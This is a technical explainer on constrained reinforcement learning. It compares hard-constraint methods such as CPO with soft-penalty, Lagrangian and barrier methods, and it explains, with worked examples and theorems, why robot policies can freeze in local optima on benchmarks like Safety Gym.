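# Local optima in constrained reinforcement learning: hard constraints compared with soft penalties

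## Constrained reinforcement learning, hard constraints and soft penalties

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a robot's control software, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards behaviour that earns more reward. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which measures something the designer wants to keep low, such as collisions or time spent in a dangerous area. The designer sets a limit on the cost and looks for the policy (the agent's rule for choosing actions) that earns the most reward within that limit.

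Training can end far from that policy. In the simplest case, a robot learns to avoid hazards by standing still and never learns to reach its goal. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) reports an example with Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), a widely used method. As the experimenters lowered the cost limit, failures became rarer and the agent became more cautious. At a limit of 0.01, it learned nothing about the task and did not move.

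Other methods produce similar results. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared eight constrained methods for training a simulated four-legged robot to walk to a series of goals while keeping out of hazardous areas. Two of them, CPPO-PID and PCPO, finished with zero reward and zero cost, which is what a robot that stays put would score. CPPO-PID penalizes the policy for cost, while PCPO projects each update back into the permitted set, so freezing is not limited to one family of methods.

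Hard constraint methods try to keep every update, or every action, within the limit. Soft penalty methods subtract a penalty for cost from the objective, so the policy can trade violation against reward during training. This may help the policy escape a local optimum, because it can break the limit for a while to cross a bad region and reach a better one. Whether it does depends on what keeps the policy at that optimum and on the details of the penalty.

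### The constrained problem

At each time step $t$ the agent observes a state $s_t$, takes an action $a_t$, and receives a reward $r_t$ and a cost $c_t$. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(a\mid s)$ of each action in each state. Its return is the total reward it can expect, with later rewards weighted less:

$$J_r(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t\Big],\qquad J_c(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t c_t\Big].$$

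The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, and $J_c$ is the same sum for cost. A Markov decision process is a problem of this kind in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. With a cost and a cost limit $d$ it becomes a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP:

$$\max_\pi\; J_r(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)\le d.$$

A policy is feasible if it meets the condition. The limit applies to the average cost per episode, so a policy that incurs no cost in nine episodes and a cost of 250 in the tenth is feasible under a limit of 25.

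The best feasible policy may have to randomise. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) notes this in its summary of the theory Eitan Altman set out in 1999. Suppose a safe route earns 1 at no cost and a risky route earns 3 at a cost of 50. If the expected cost is limited to 25, the best policy takes the risky route half the time and earns 2 on average. For small problems with known dynamics, linear programming can find such policies by optimising over occupancy measures (the discounted frequency with which a policy visits each state-action pair).

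A robot's neural network policy, by contrast, depends on thousands of parameters $\theta$, and the dynamics are unknown. Training uses sampled experience to change the current policy in small steps, so it can get stuck in a local optimum.

### Local optima, stalls and other ways to get stuck

A feasible policy $\pi$ is a local optimum if no small feasible change improves it, although a better feasible policy exists elsewhere. For some distance $D$ between policies and some $\varepsilon>0$,

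$$J_r(\pi')\le J_r(\pi)\quad\text{for every } \pi' \text{ with } J_c(\pi')\le d \text{ and } D(\pi',\pi)<\varepsilon.$$

Under this definition, a local optimum depends on the problem and the class of policies, not on the training algorithm. Any method that makes only small feasible improvements will stay at a local optimum once it reaches one.

A stall occurs when the update rule fails to improve a policy that is not a local optimum. A small feasible change would improve the policy, and another update rule starting from the same policy would make that change.

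Slow learning and poor exploration can produce the same learning curve. A slow learner is still improving and will get further with more training. Under poor exploration, a better policy exists and the update rule would move towards it, but the agent never tries the actions that would reveal it, so the samples contain no evidence of the reward. Telling these apart requires restarting from the frozen policy with a different update rule, more training, or data from a policy that explores more. A local optimum becomes the likely explanation only when none of these improves the policy.

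Suppose a motionless robot incurs zero cost under a limit of 25. If cost varies smoothly with the policy's parameters, every sufficiently small change to the policy stays within the limit, so the constraint cannot be what makes the policy a local optimum. Either no small change raises reward, in which case unconstrained training would get stuck there too, or the cause is a stall, slow learning or poor exploration. With a limit of zero, the constraint itself can keep the policy stuck, because any change that gives an unsafe action some small probability breaks the limit.

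Papers do not always make these distinctions. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* uses the term "local optima" for its motionless agent, but it describes an exploration problem, in which the agent overfits to early punishment and afterwards samples only a narrow region of states. In *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent must reach a target at low cost without entering unsafe states. It stayed nearly stationary when the training signal for reaching the target was too weak and the cost objective dominated. Standing still may then be close to the global optimum of the objective in use, rather than a poor local optimum.

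### What "hard" and "soft" refer to

The words "hard" and "soft" are confusing because some authors apply them to the limit, others to the sequence of updates, and others to individual actions.

Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, call a constraint hard when it allows no unsafe events, so that $d=0$. They require this only of the finished policy. Training happens in simulation or another contained setting, where accidents do no harm. A method built on penalties can therefore aim at a hard constraint in this sense.

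For others, a constraint is hard when every policy produced during training stays within the limit, whatever the limit is. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) designed CPO with this aim in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, and *Embedding Safety into RL* (2024) proposes trust regions that contain only safe policies. The two usages conflict. *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2022) refers to "hard constraint satisfaction" but tests on tasks with limits of 50 and 0.5, which Wagner and colleagues would class as soft constraints.

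In robotics, a hard constraint often applies to each individual action. Kushwaha and colleagues give the example of a torque limit on a robot arm, which must hold at every step because exceeding it even once can ruin the hardware. Designers often enforce such constraints with a filter outside the policy that replaces an unsafe action with a nearby safe one before the robot executes it.

A constraint may be called "soft" because some violation is acceptable in the final policy, as with a constraint on wear and tear or any fixed trade-off between reward and cost. It may also be called soft because violation is acceptable during training, even though the final policy must meet the limit. *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2025) distinguishes *safe exploration*, where the constraint holds throughout training, from *safe convergence*, where it applies only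 to the final policy.

None of these labels means that a method is guaranteed to satisfy its constraint. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui) sorts the literature into seven ways of writing the constraint, from a limit on expected total cost to a limit that must hold with certainty at every step. It also marks which algorithms guarantee safety during training and which only after convergence. CPO, the standard example of a hard method, receives neither mark.

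The comparisons that follow use the words in these senses:

| Comparison | "Hard" | "Soft" |
|---|---|---|
| Theorems and counterexamples | Every update stays feasible | Violation tolerated during training |
| Analysis of penalties | Every update stays feasible | Violation tolerated during training |
| Benchmarks that allow some cost | Every update aims to stay feasible | Violation tolerated during training |
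| Constructed case and benchmarks that allow no cost | No unsafe event in the final policy | Violation tolerated during training |
| Filters | Every action corrected | Violation tolerated during training |
| Rare, severe costs | A cap on risk, for example on conditional value at risk | A charge for risk, with some violation acceptable in the final policy |

### How each family updates the policy

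**Constrained Policy Optimization.** CPO solves a small constrained problem at every update:

$$\pi_{k+1}=\arg\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}\big[A_r^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big]\;\;\text{s.t.}\;\; J_c(\pi_k)+\tfrac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[A_c^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big]\le d,\;\; \bar D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k)\le\delta.$$

Each update chooses the policy with the highest predicted reward among those that are close to the current policy and whose predicted cost is within the limit. The advantage $A_r^{\pi_k}(s,a)$ measures how much more reward action $a$ is expected to bring in state $s$ than the current policy's average choice there, and $A_c^{\pi_k}$ measures the same difference for cost. The expectations use states visited by the current policy and actions chosen by the new one. The average Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\bar D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far the new policy's action probabilities have shifted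 from the current policy's, and the policies within distance $\delta$ form the trust region.

Sometimes no policy in the trust region meets the predicted limit, typically after a bad step has carried the policy well over it. CPO then makes a recovery step,

$$\theta_{k+1}=\theta_k-\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{b^{\top}H^{-1}b}}\;H^{-1}b,$$

where $b$ is the gradient of the cost and $H$ the curvature of the divergence. This is the largest step the trust region allows in the direction that lowers cost fastest. The gradient of the reward does not appear in it. Achiam and colleagues defend the choice as the limit of the ordinary update when the overlap between trust region and feasible set shrinks to nothing. It is also an obvious suspect for a stall, because a policy in recovery can give up rewarding behaviour that a slightly less greedy reduction in cost would have kept.

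CPO's hardness is approximate. Its predictions hold only near the current policy, and Achiam and colleagues bound the resulting overshoot:

$$J_c(\pi_{k+1})\le d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_c}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\epsilon_c$ is the largest expected cost advantage, in absolute value, in any state. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\delta=0.01$ the factor in front of $\epsilon_c$ is about 1,400. A guarantee that loose says little about any particular run.

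**Lagrangian methods.** These put a price $\lambda$, the multiplier, on each unit of cost and learn the price alongside the policy:

$$\theta_{k+1}=\theta_k+\eta_\theta\nabla_\theta\big(J_r(\pi_\theta)-\lambda_k J_c(\pi_\theta)\big),\qquad \lambda_{k+1}=\max\{0,\;\lambda_k+\eta_\lambda(J_c(\pi_k)-d)\}.$$

Training adjusts the policy to increase the reward minus the cost times a Lagrange multiplier, which rises when the cost exceeds its limit and falls when the cost is below it. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) gives the multiplier the smaller step size $\eta_\lambda$, so that the policy has time to respond to each change in the multiplier. The paper proves convergence to a feasible policy, assuming that every local minimum of the cost is feasible. Its example is a robot with a limit on average torque, which can always satisfy the limit by applying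 no torque. A policy that keeps the robot motionless would meet the guarantee, because the guarantee concerns feasibility rather than reward.

The multiplier carries over from one update to the next, rising when cost exceeds the limit and falling when cost is below it. If a robot stops moving and incurs zero cost under a limit of 25, the multiplier falls by $25\,\eta_\lambda$ at every update until it reaches zero, after which the policy follows reward alone. Under a limit of zero, the robot cannot escape this way, because cost cannot fall below the limit and so the multiplier can rise or hold but never fall. Starting the multiplier too high also harms performance. Achiam and colleagues started a Lagrangian method at a multiplier of 1,000 on their simplest robot, and it kept within the limit but could lose a substantial part of its return.

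CPO also has a multiplier on the cost constraint, which comes from solving the constrained problem at each update. CPO computes this multiplier from scratch for the current policy each time, whereas a Lagrangian method carries it over from earlier updates.

The simplest soft penalty uses a constant weight $\lambda$ and maximises $J_r(\pi)-\lambda J_c(\pi)$. The right weight can't be worked out from the constraint limit before training, and a poor choice can badly harm the result. Achiam and colleagues tested fixed weights on a four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a circle but had to stay inside a narrower safe zone. With $\lambda=1$ the robot incurred massive costs, and with $\lambda=5$ it kept cost down but never learned to earn any reward. Tessler and colleagues found that a weight also does not carry over from one robot to another. With a weight of 0.1 on torque, the simulated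 Ant robot still earned a reward of 1,012, compared with 1,313 without a penalty, while the HalfCheetah robot's reward fell from 2,990 to just below zero.

Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization (P3O), from Zhang and colleagues, also works with a fixed weight $\kappa$ but charges only for cost above the limit:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}\big[A_r^{\pi_k}\big]-\kappa\,\max\!\Big\{0,\;\mathbb{E}\big[A_c^{\pi_k}\big]+(1-\gamma)\big(J_c(\pi_k)-d\big)\Big\}.$$

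The $\max\{0,\cdot\}$ is the ReLU function used in neural networks. It is zero while predicted cost is within the limit and increases linearly above it. P3O has no recovery step, because reward stays in the objective even when the policy is far over the limit. It uses clipping from Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard unconstrained method, instead of an explicit trust region. Clipping removes the incentive to move far from the current policy in one update. If $\kappa$ is finite but large enough, the penalised update problem has the same optimum as the constrained one.

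**Quadratic penalties.** Here the charge is the square of the excess:

$$\max_\pi\; J_r(\pi)-\mu\,\max\{0,\;J_c(\pi)-d\}^2.$$

A quadratic penalty, $\mu$ times the square of the violation, penalizes large violations heavily and tiny ones hardly at all. If each extra unit of cost adds one unit of reward, a policy with $\mu=0.1$ settles five units above the limit. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Optimization under Uncertainty* (2020) applies the square to the violation at each time step and tightens the constraints beforehand to leave a margin. According to the paper, a large $\mu$ makes the policy over-conservative and a small one makes it ignore the constraints. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) builds a policy gradient method on the quadratic penalty. In *Exterior Penalty Policy Optimization with Penalty Metric Network under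 Constraints*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2024) use a separate network to choose the penalty based on the degree of violation.

**Log barriers.** A barrier charges the policy before it reaches the limit. *IPO* (2019), short for Interior-point Policy Optimization, adds a logarithm to the PPO objective:

$$\max_\theta\; L^{\mathrm{CLIP}}(\theta)+\frac{1}{t}\log\big(d-J_c(\pi_\theta)\big).$$

As cost approaches $d$, the logarithm goes to minus infinity, so in principle the policy never exceeds the limit and the barrier, though written as a penalty, acts as a hard constraint. A larger $t$ reduces the barrier's effect away from the limit, but *CSPO* (2026) points out that it also makes the gradients near the limit steeper. The method needs a feasible policy to start from, and it can't be used with a limit of zero, because the logarithm requires cost strictly below the limit.

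*Embedding Safety into RL* moves the barrier from the objective into the trust region. Its method, C-TRPO, uses a distance between policies that becomes infinite as predicted cost reaches the limit. A single update can therefore close only a fixed fraction of the remaining gap between predicted cost and the limit. The distance is undefined outside the feasible set, so C-TRPO, like CPO, uses a recovery step there.

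Hard-constraint and soft-penalty methods differ most in how heavily they penalize one more unit of cost, and in whether that penalty still applies when the policy already satisfies the constraint.

| Method | Price of extra cost below the limit | Price of extra cost above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| CPO | Zero, unless the next update would reach the limit | Whatever restores feasibility; in recovery, reward counts for nothing |
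| Lagrangian | $\lambda_k$, falling | $\lambda_k$, rising |
| Plain fixed penalty | $\lambda$ | $\lambda$ |
| P3O | Zero | $\kappa$ |
| Quadratic penalty | Zero | $2\mu$ times the excess |
| Log barrier | $1/\big(t\,(d-J_c)\big)$ | Undefined |

The middle column applies to a robot frozen at zero cost under a positive limit. P3O and the quadratic penalty leave the robot free to pursue reward, as does CPO once it is out of recovery. The plain fixed penalty always penalises cost, starting from the first unit. Knowing that a method uses a soft penalty is therefore not enough to predict whether it will get a policy moving again.

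### Safety Gym and Safety Gymnasium

Much of the experimental evidence comes from one family of simulated environments, OpenAI's Safety Gym, released in November 2019. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei) describes its design. It has three robots: Point, which turns and drives on a plane; Car, which has two driven wheels; and Doggo, a quadruped with twelve joint controls. Each robot faces three tasks. In Goal it moves to a marked area, in Button it presses the highlighted button, and in Push it shoves a box to a target. After each success a new target appears. The robot also earns a small reward for every movement in the right direction, so it doesn't have to find the goal by luck.

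The dangers are hazards (circles on the floor that the robot should not enter), fragile vases, pillars, wrong buttons, and moving objects called gremlins. The layout changes at random with every episode. Each pairing of robot and task has two levels of clutter, for a total of 18 constrained environments.

Cost is the undiscounted number of time steps in a 1,000-step episode during which the robot does anything unsafe. A step adds only 1, however many things go wrong at once. Ray and colleagues set the limit at 25, so a feasible policy may be unsafe in up to 2.5 per cent of steps on average. The environments do not specify a limit, which Ray and colleagues regard as the designer's choice, but 25 has become the usual figure.

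Safety-Gymnasium, the successor from Ji and colleagues, rebuilds the suite on current simulation software. It adds two robots (a racing car and an ant), further tasks such as running in a circle or running fast under a speed limit, and versions with several agents or with only camera input. A companion library, SafePO, provides 16 algorithms. Ji and colleagues also use a cost limit of 25. They report reward as a fraction of what unconstrained PPO earns and cost as a fraction of the limit, so a reported cost of 1.00 equals the limit.

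In the Goal tasks with only hazards, the hazards do not move, so a robot that starts clear of them and stays put has a cost of zero. In the Button tasks, a gremlin may still run into a motionless robot. Ray and colleagues rank every policy that breaks the cost limit below every policy that keeps it, so a motionless robot with zero cost ranks above one that reaches every goal but breaks the limit with a cost of 26.

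Wagner and colleagues object to using a positive limit. They argue that no failures are acceptable when a single one is catastrophic, and that choosing a limit such as 25 confuses the definition of the problem with a setting of the algorithm. Their experiments use Safety Gymnasium tasks with the limit set to zero.

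## Theorems: when every local optimum is a global one

In some constrained problems, every local optimum is also a best feasible policy. If a robot in such a problem freezes and its return is far below the best, a local optimum cannot be the cause. The theorems that identify these problems mostly concern tabular policies, which store a separate probability for every action in every state. The proofs rely on representing a policy by how often it reaches each state and takes each action there, rather than by its action probabilities in each state.

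### Non-convex in the policy, linear in the occupancy measure

A set is convex if the line segment between any two of its points stays inside it. A function is concave if, along any such segment, it never falls below the straight-line interpolation between its values at the endpoints. When a concave function is maximised over a convex set, any local optimum is global.

A CMDP generally lacks this form when written in the policy's parameters. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods*, prove it with a small example (their Lemma 5). They put a floor under a utility where a CMDP usually puts a ceiling on a cost, but the example translates directly. An agent first chooses whether to stop, which earns and costs nothing, or to go on. If it goes on, it chooses between a right action with reward 1 and a wrong action with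 cost 1. With probability $p$ of going on and $q$ of then acting rightly,

$$J_r=pq,\qquad J_c=p(1-q).$$

The policies $p=q=10/11$ and $p=q=1/11$ each have a cost of 0.083, so both are feasible under a limit of 0.1. Ding and colleagues compute the probabilities from parameters through the softmax function, and the midpoint between the two sets of parameters gives $p=q=1/2$, which has a cost of 0.25. The feasible set is therefore not convex. The reward is not concave either, because the policies $p=q=3/4$ and $p=q=1/4$ earn 5/16 on average, while the policy halfway between them earns 4/16.

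This happens because the totals contain products of action probabilities. How often the agent takes a given action in the second state depends on $p$ as well as $q$. With only one state, both totals would be linear in the action probabilities.

The occupancy measure removes the products by treating the visit frequencies themselves as the unknowns:

$$\rho_\pi(s,a)=m_0(s,a)+\gamma\,m_1(s,a)+\gamma^2 m_2(s,a)+\cdots$$

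Here $m_t(s,a)$ is the probability that an agent following $\pi$ is in state $s$ at step $t$ and takes action $a$ there. Return is then the sum of $\rho_\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a)$ over all states and actions, and total cost is the same sum with $c(s,a)$. Finding the best feasible policy becomes a linear programme:

$$\max_{\rho\ge 0}\sum_{s,a}\rho(s,a)\,r(s,a)\quad\text{s.t.}\quad\sum_{s,a}\rho(s,a)\,c(s,a)\le d,$$
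$$\sum_a\rho(s,a)=\nu(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}P(s\mid s',a')\,\rho(s',a')\quad\text{for every state } s.$$

Here $\nu(s)$ is the probability of starting in state $s$ and $P$ gives the transition probabilities. The last line is a conservation rule that requires visits to a state to equal starts there plus discounted arrivals. Dividing $\rho(s,a)$ by its sum over all actions in state $s$ recovers the policy.

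In the example from Ding and colleagues, an equal mixture of the occupancy measures of the two feasible policies also has a cost of 0.083, so it is feasible too. The policy that produces this mixture has $p=0.5$ but $q=0.83$, because nearly all visits to the second state come from the policy that often continues to that state, and that policy usually takes the right action there.

Reward and cost do not conflict in that example, since $p=q=1$ earns the maximum at no cost. A small change brings in a conflict. Suppose a robot either stays at its dock, which earns nothing, or sets out. Once out, it takes a slow route (reward 1, no cost) or a fast route (reward 3, cost 1). The cost limit is 0.25, and there is no discounting because the episode ends after two decisions. With probability $p$ of setting out and $q$ of then taking the fast route, the problem is

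$$\max_{p,q}\;p(1+2q)\quad\text{s.t.}\quad pq\le 0.25.$$

The feasible set is again non-convex. The policies $(p,q)=(1,\,0.25)$ and $(0.25,\,1)$ both use up the limit exactly, and the point halfway between them costs 0.39. In occupancy form the unknowns are the frequencies of the three outcomes, which add up to 1:

$$\max\;x_{\text{slow}}+3x_{\text{fast}}\quad\text{s.t.}\quad x_{\text{stay}}+x_{\text{slow}}+x_{\text{fast}}=1,\quad x_{\text{fast}}\le 0.25.$$

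The solution is plain to see. The robot always sets out, takes the fast route a quarter of the time and earns 1.5.

The policy $(0.25,\,1)$ earns only 0.75. It is not a local optimum, as the next argument shows, even though setting out more often breaks the limit and taking the fast route less often lowers the reward.

### Hidden convexity and KKT points

*Global Solutions to Non-Convex Functional Constrained Problems with Hidden Convexity* (Fatkhullin, He and colleagues, 2025) studies problems that become convex after an invertible change of variables. The same change must make both the objective and the constraint convex, and its inverse must be Lipschitz, meaning that a change in the new variables produces at most a proportional change in the old ones. Only the proof needs the change of variables, so an algorithm can work directly on the original, non-convex problem. In a CMDP, the old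 variables are the policy's action probabilities and the new ones are the occupancy measure.

Take a feasible policy $\pi$ that earns less than the best feasible policy $\pi^*$. Mix their occupancy measures in proportions $1-\alpha$ and $\alpha$, and let $\pi_\alpha$ be the policy that produces the mixture. Then

$$J_r(\pi_\alpha)=(1-\alpha)J_r(\pi)+\alpha J_r(\pi^*),\qquad J_c(\pi_\alpha)=(1-\alpha)J_c(\pi)+\alpha J_c(\pi^*)\le d.$$

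The new policy is feasible and earns more. By the Lipschitz condition, a small enough $\alpha$ also brings it as close to $\pi$ as desired, so $\pi$ cannot be a local optimum. For the robot at $(0.25,\,1)$, mixing in one per cent of the best policy gives $p=0.2575$ and $q=0.971$. Cost stays at 0.25 and reward rises from 0.75 to 0.7575. Changing only $p$ or only $q$ would not give a feasible policy with higher reward.

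The optimal policy $\pi^*$ is unknown during training, so the algorithm needs a test that uses only local information. The usual test is the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions. A feasible policy is a KKT point if, for some multiplier $\lambda\ge0$, the gradient of $J_r-\lambda J_c$ is zero, apart from components that push a probability below 0 or above 1. The multiplier must be zero unless the policy's cost is exactly at the limit.

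The robot's best policy, $(1,\,0.25)$, passes the test with $\lambda=2$. The derivative with respect to $q$ is $p(2-\lambda)=0$, and the derivative with respect to $p$ is 1, which is allowed because $p$ is already at its upper bound. At $(0.25,\,1)$, the derivative with respect to $p$ is $3-\lambda$, which is zero only if $\lambda=3$. The derivative with respect to $q$ is then $-0.25$, and $q$ is free to decrease, so this policy fails the test.

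Proposition 1 of Fatkhullin and colleagues establishes that in a hidden convex problem every KKT point is a global optimum, provided the change of variables is differentiable there. The proof has four steps:

1. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the policy equals the gradient with respect to the occupancy measure multiplied by a matrix, the transposed Jacobian of the change of variables.
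2. Because the inverse map is Lipschitz, this matrix is invertible. It cannot turn a non-zero vector into zero, so if the gradients balance for the policy, they also balance for the occupancy measure, with the same multiplier.
3. The problem in the occupancy measure is convex, and in a convex problem the KKT conditions are enough to guarantee a global optimum.
4. Each occupancy measure corresponds to one policy, so the original policy is globally optimal too.

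The converse, that the best feasible policy is always a KKT point, requires Slater's condition, which is that some policy satisfies the constraint with strict inequality. The mixing argument holds without this condition.

Zhang, Koppel and colleagues (2020) had already proved a version without a separate constraint in *Variational Policy Gradient Method for Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities*. If the objective is a concave function of the occupancy measure and the map meets similar conditions, every stationary point is a global optimum. This result applies to minimizing cost alone, so an algorithm that only reduces cost cannot get stuck at an infeasible local minimum when a feasible policy exists. Tessler and colleagues had to assume this for their Lagrangian method. The result also applies to reward minus a convex penalty on total cost, so adding such a penalty creates no poor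 local optima.

When these conditions hold, every local optimum is global, so soft penalties have no advantage in escaping local optima, although a hard constraint method can still stall.

### Algorithms that reach the optimum

Even without poor local optima, finding the best policy in reasonable time still requires a suitable algorithm. Fatkhullin and colleagues construct several. Their proximal method solves a sequence of easier problems, adding a quadratic term to both the objective and the constraint that penalizes moving away from the current policy. It also relaxes the constraint's limit by a small amount $\tau$. Mixing in a little of the best policy always gives a point strictly inside the relaxed constraint, so every subproblem satisfies Slater's condition even when the original problem does not. No policy in the main sequence exceeds the original limit by more than $\tau$. In that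 respect, the method resembles a hard constraint method with a trust region.

The table gives the number of gradient and function evaluations these algorithms need to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best value while exceeding the limit by at most $\varepsilon$. It omits constant and logarithmic factors. "Smooth" means gradients change at a bounded rate.

| Problem | Extra condition | Evaluations |
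|---|---|---|
| Non-smooth | None | $1/\varepsilon^3$ |
| Smooth | None | $1/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Smooth | Slater's condition with margin $\sigma$ | $1/(\sigma\varepsilon)$ |
| Smooth | Best feasible value known in advance | $1/\varepsilon$ |
| Smooth | Zero duality gap, with a known upper bound $\bar\lambda$ on the multiplier | $\bar\lambda/\varepsilon$ |

Smooth unconstrained problems of this kind take about $1/\varepsilon$ too, so in favourable cases the constraint adds little to this figure. The guarantees apply to the final policy, but Fatkhullin and colleagues tested the algorithms only on small and medium-sized optimisation problems, not on robots with neural network policies.

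A Lagrangian method can reach the optimum as well. Ding and colleagues combine a multiplier update with the natural policy gradient, which rescales the gradient to account for how much each parameter changes the policy's action probabilities. For tabular softmax policies with exact gradients and rewards between 0 and 1, they prove that after $T$ updates

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big(J_r(\pi^*)-J_r(\pi_t)\big)\le\frac{7}{(1-\gamma)^2\sqrt T}.$$

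Average violation shrinks at the same rate, with a constant of $2/\sigma+4\sigma$ instead of 7. The bound does not depend on the number of states, but it is loose. With $\gamma=0.99$, the largest possible return is 100, and guaranteeing an average gap of 1 takes 4.9 billion updates. Practical runs may do far better, though the theorem does not guarantee it.

The result for the plain gradient version requires the starting policy to already earn at least as much reward as the best feasible policy. That rules out starting from a robot frozen at low reward, where an escape guarantee would be most useful.

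### What the conditions exclude

**Every state must receive visits.** If the robot never leaves its dock, $q$ has no effect on the occupancy measure. Many policies then share one occupancy measure, and the map has no inverse. This can create a real local optimum. Suppose staying at the dock now earns 1.5, so that

$$J_r=1.5+p(2q-0.5).$$

A robot with $p=0$ and $q=0.1$ is at a local optimum that the constraint does not cause. Setting out would lower its return, because it would usually take the slow route and earn 1, and changing $q$ has no effect while it stays put. Every nearby policy earns 1.5 or less, although the best feasible policy, $(0.25,\,1)$, earns 1.875.

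If one episode in ten started with the robot already out, the trap would disappear. Taking the fast route would be better in those episodes, so $q$ would rise and setting out would become worthwhile. Zhang, Koppel and colleagues prove that the map is invertible for tabular policies when every state has a positive starting probability. They bound the Lipschitz constant of the inverse by 2 divided by the smallest such probability. With 10,000 states and a uniform start, the bound is 20,000, and the number of main iterations in the proximal method's guarantee grows with the square of this constant. The proof does not apply to continuous state spaces, where every individual state can have a starting probability of zero.

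In *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019) prove a lower bound for unconstrained problems showing that methods using only first-order gradients must depend on coverage, even when the gradients are exact. They measure coverage by comparing how often the best policy visits each state with how likely training is to start there.

**The policy class must be rich enough** to include a policy that produces each mixture, or the mixing argument fails. Suppose the robot cannot tell the dock from the road and must use the same probability for both decisions, so $p=q$. Its occupancy measures form a curve, and mixtures of two points on the curve generally lie off it. The best feasible policy in this class has $p=q=0.5$ and earns 1 instead of 1.5.

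Neural networks can also have the opposite problem, because many settings of the weights give the same policy. Fatkhullin and colleagues show that their argument still holds if the map is invertible only locally, or has a suitable generalised inverse, but a network must still satisfy that weaker condition. For general policy classes, Ding and colleagues add an error term for what the class cannot represent. With $\gamma=0.99$, a squared error of only 0.0001 raises their bound on the reward gap above 100, the largest possible return, so the bound no longer guarantees anything.

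**Reward and cost must become convex under the same map.** In an ordinary CMDP they do, because both are linear in the same occupancy measure. Fatkhullin and colleagues prove that if the two need different maps, the problem is NP-hard, so no algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time unless P = NP.

The proof encodes integer programming, in which the unknowns must be whole numbers. It pairs each unknown $y_i$ with a second variable $z_i$. The constraint forces $z_i=\cos(2\pi y_i)$, which equals 1 only when $y_i$ is a whole number, and the objective penalises values of $z_i$ other than 1. The objective is convex in the original variables. A change of variables makes the constraint convex but does not preserve the convexity of the objective. Even a two-dimensional example in the paper has a second, worse minimum.

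In this construction, neither function has a poor stationary point when optimised alone, but their combination does. It is therefore not enough to check that a robot can learn the task without the constraint and can learn to be safe without the task.

In practice, the maps can differ because reward and cost are discounted differently. Safety Gym's cost is undiscounted, whereas training usually discounts later rewards. Return and cost then depend on differently weighted visit frequencies, so Proposition 1 no longer applies directly. This does not make any particular Safety Gym task NP-hard, since the hardness result concerns the worst case.

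**Gradients must be accurate and large enough to use.** A softmax policy that sets out with probability $p$ has a gradient proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is about 250 times smaller at $p=0.001$ than at $p=0.5$. Agarwal and colleagues identify these vanishing gradients at poor, nearly deterministic policies as a serious practical issue. They prove only that training with the plain softmax gradient converges eventually, but they prove that the natural gradient needs at most $2/((1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon)$ updates to reach an error of $\varepsilon$, or 20,000 for $\gamma=0.99$ and $\varepsilon=1$. Even in a problem with no poor local optimum, two update rules can therefore take very different times to leave the same starting policy.

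Sampling adds another obstacle. The method from Ding and colleagues needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^4$ sampled trajectories to reach an error of $\varepsilon$, so halving the error takes 16 times as much data. A robot that almost never sets out collects almost no data about the road, and its estimated gradient may be zero even though the true gradient is not.

### The zero duality gap

Lagrangian methods are often justified by a different theorem. For a given multiplier, let

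$$g(\lambda)=\max_\pi\big\{J_r(\pi)-\lambda\,(J_c(\pi)-d)\big\}.$$

The value $g(\lambda)$ is never less than the best feasible return, because the term in $\lambda$ cannot lower the score of a feasible policy. The dual problem is to choose the multiplier $\lambda$ that minimizes $g(\lambda)$. The duality gap is the difference between that minimum and the best feasible return.

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, prove that the gap is zero when rewards and costs are bounded and Slater's condition holds. Their proof considers the best return as a function of the cost limit. Mixing the occupancy measures of the best policies for two limits gives a policy that satisfies the averaged limit and earns the averaged return. The function is therefore concave, which together with Slater's condition closes the gap. For the original robot,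 whose dock pays nothing, the best return is $1+2d$ for limits between 0 and 1. The slope, 2, is the multiplier. The dual function is

$$g(\lambda)=0.25\lambda+\max\{1,\;3-\lambda\},$$

and its minimum is 1.5, at $\lambda=2$, which matches the best feasible return.

The values agree, but the multiplier does not determine the policy. At $\lambda=2$, every policy that always sets out maximises the Lagrangian, whatever its choice of route. These policies include always taking the slow route, which earns 1, and always taking the fast route, which incurs four times the permitted cost. The fast route is the unique best choice when the multiplier is slightly below 2, and the slow route is when it is slightly above. A learner that fully optimises the policy after each change in the multiplier will jump between the two routes and never settle on the right mixture.

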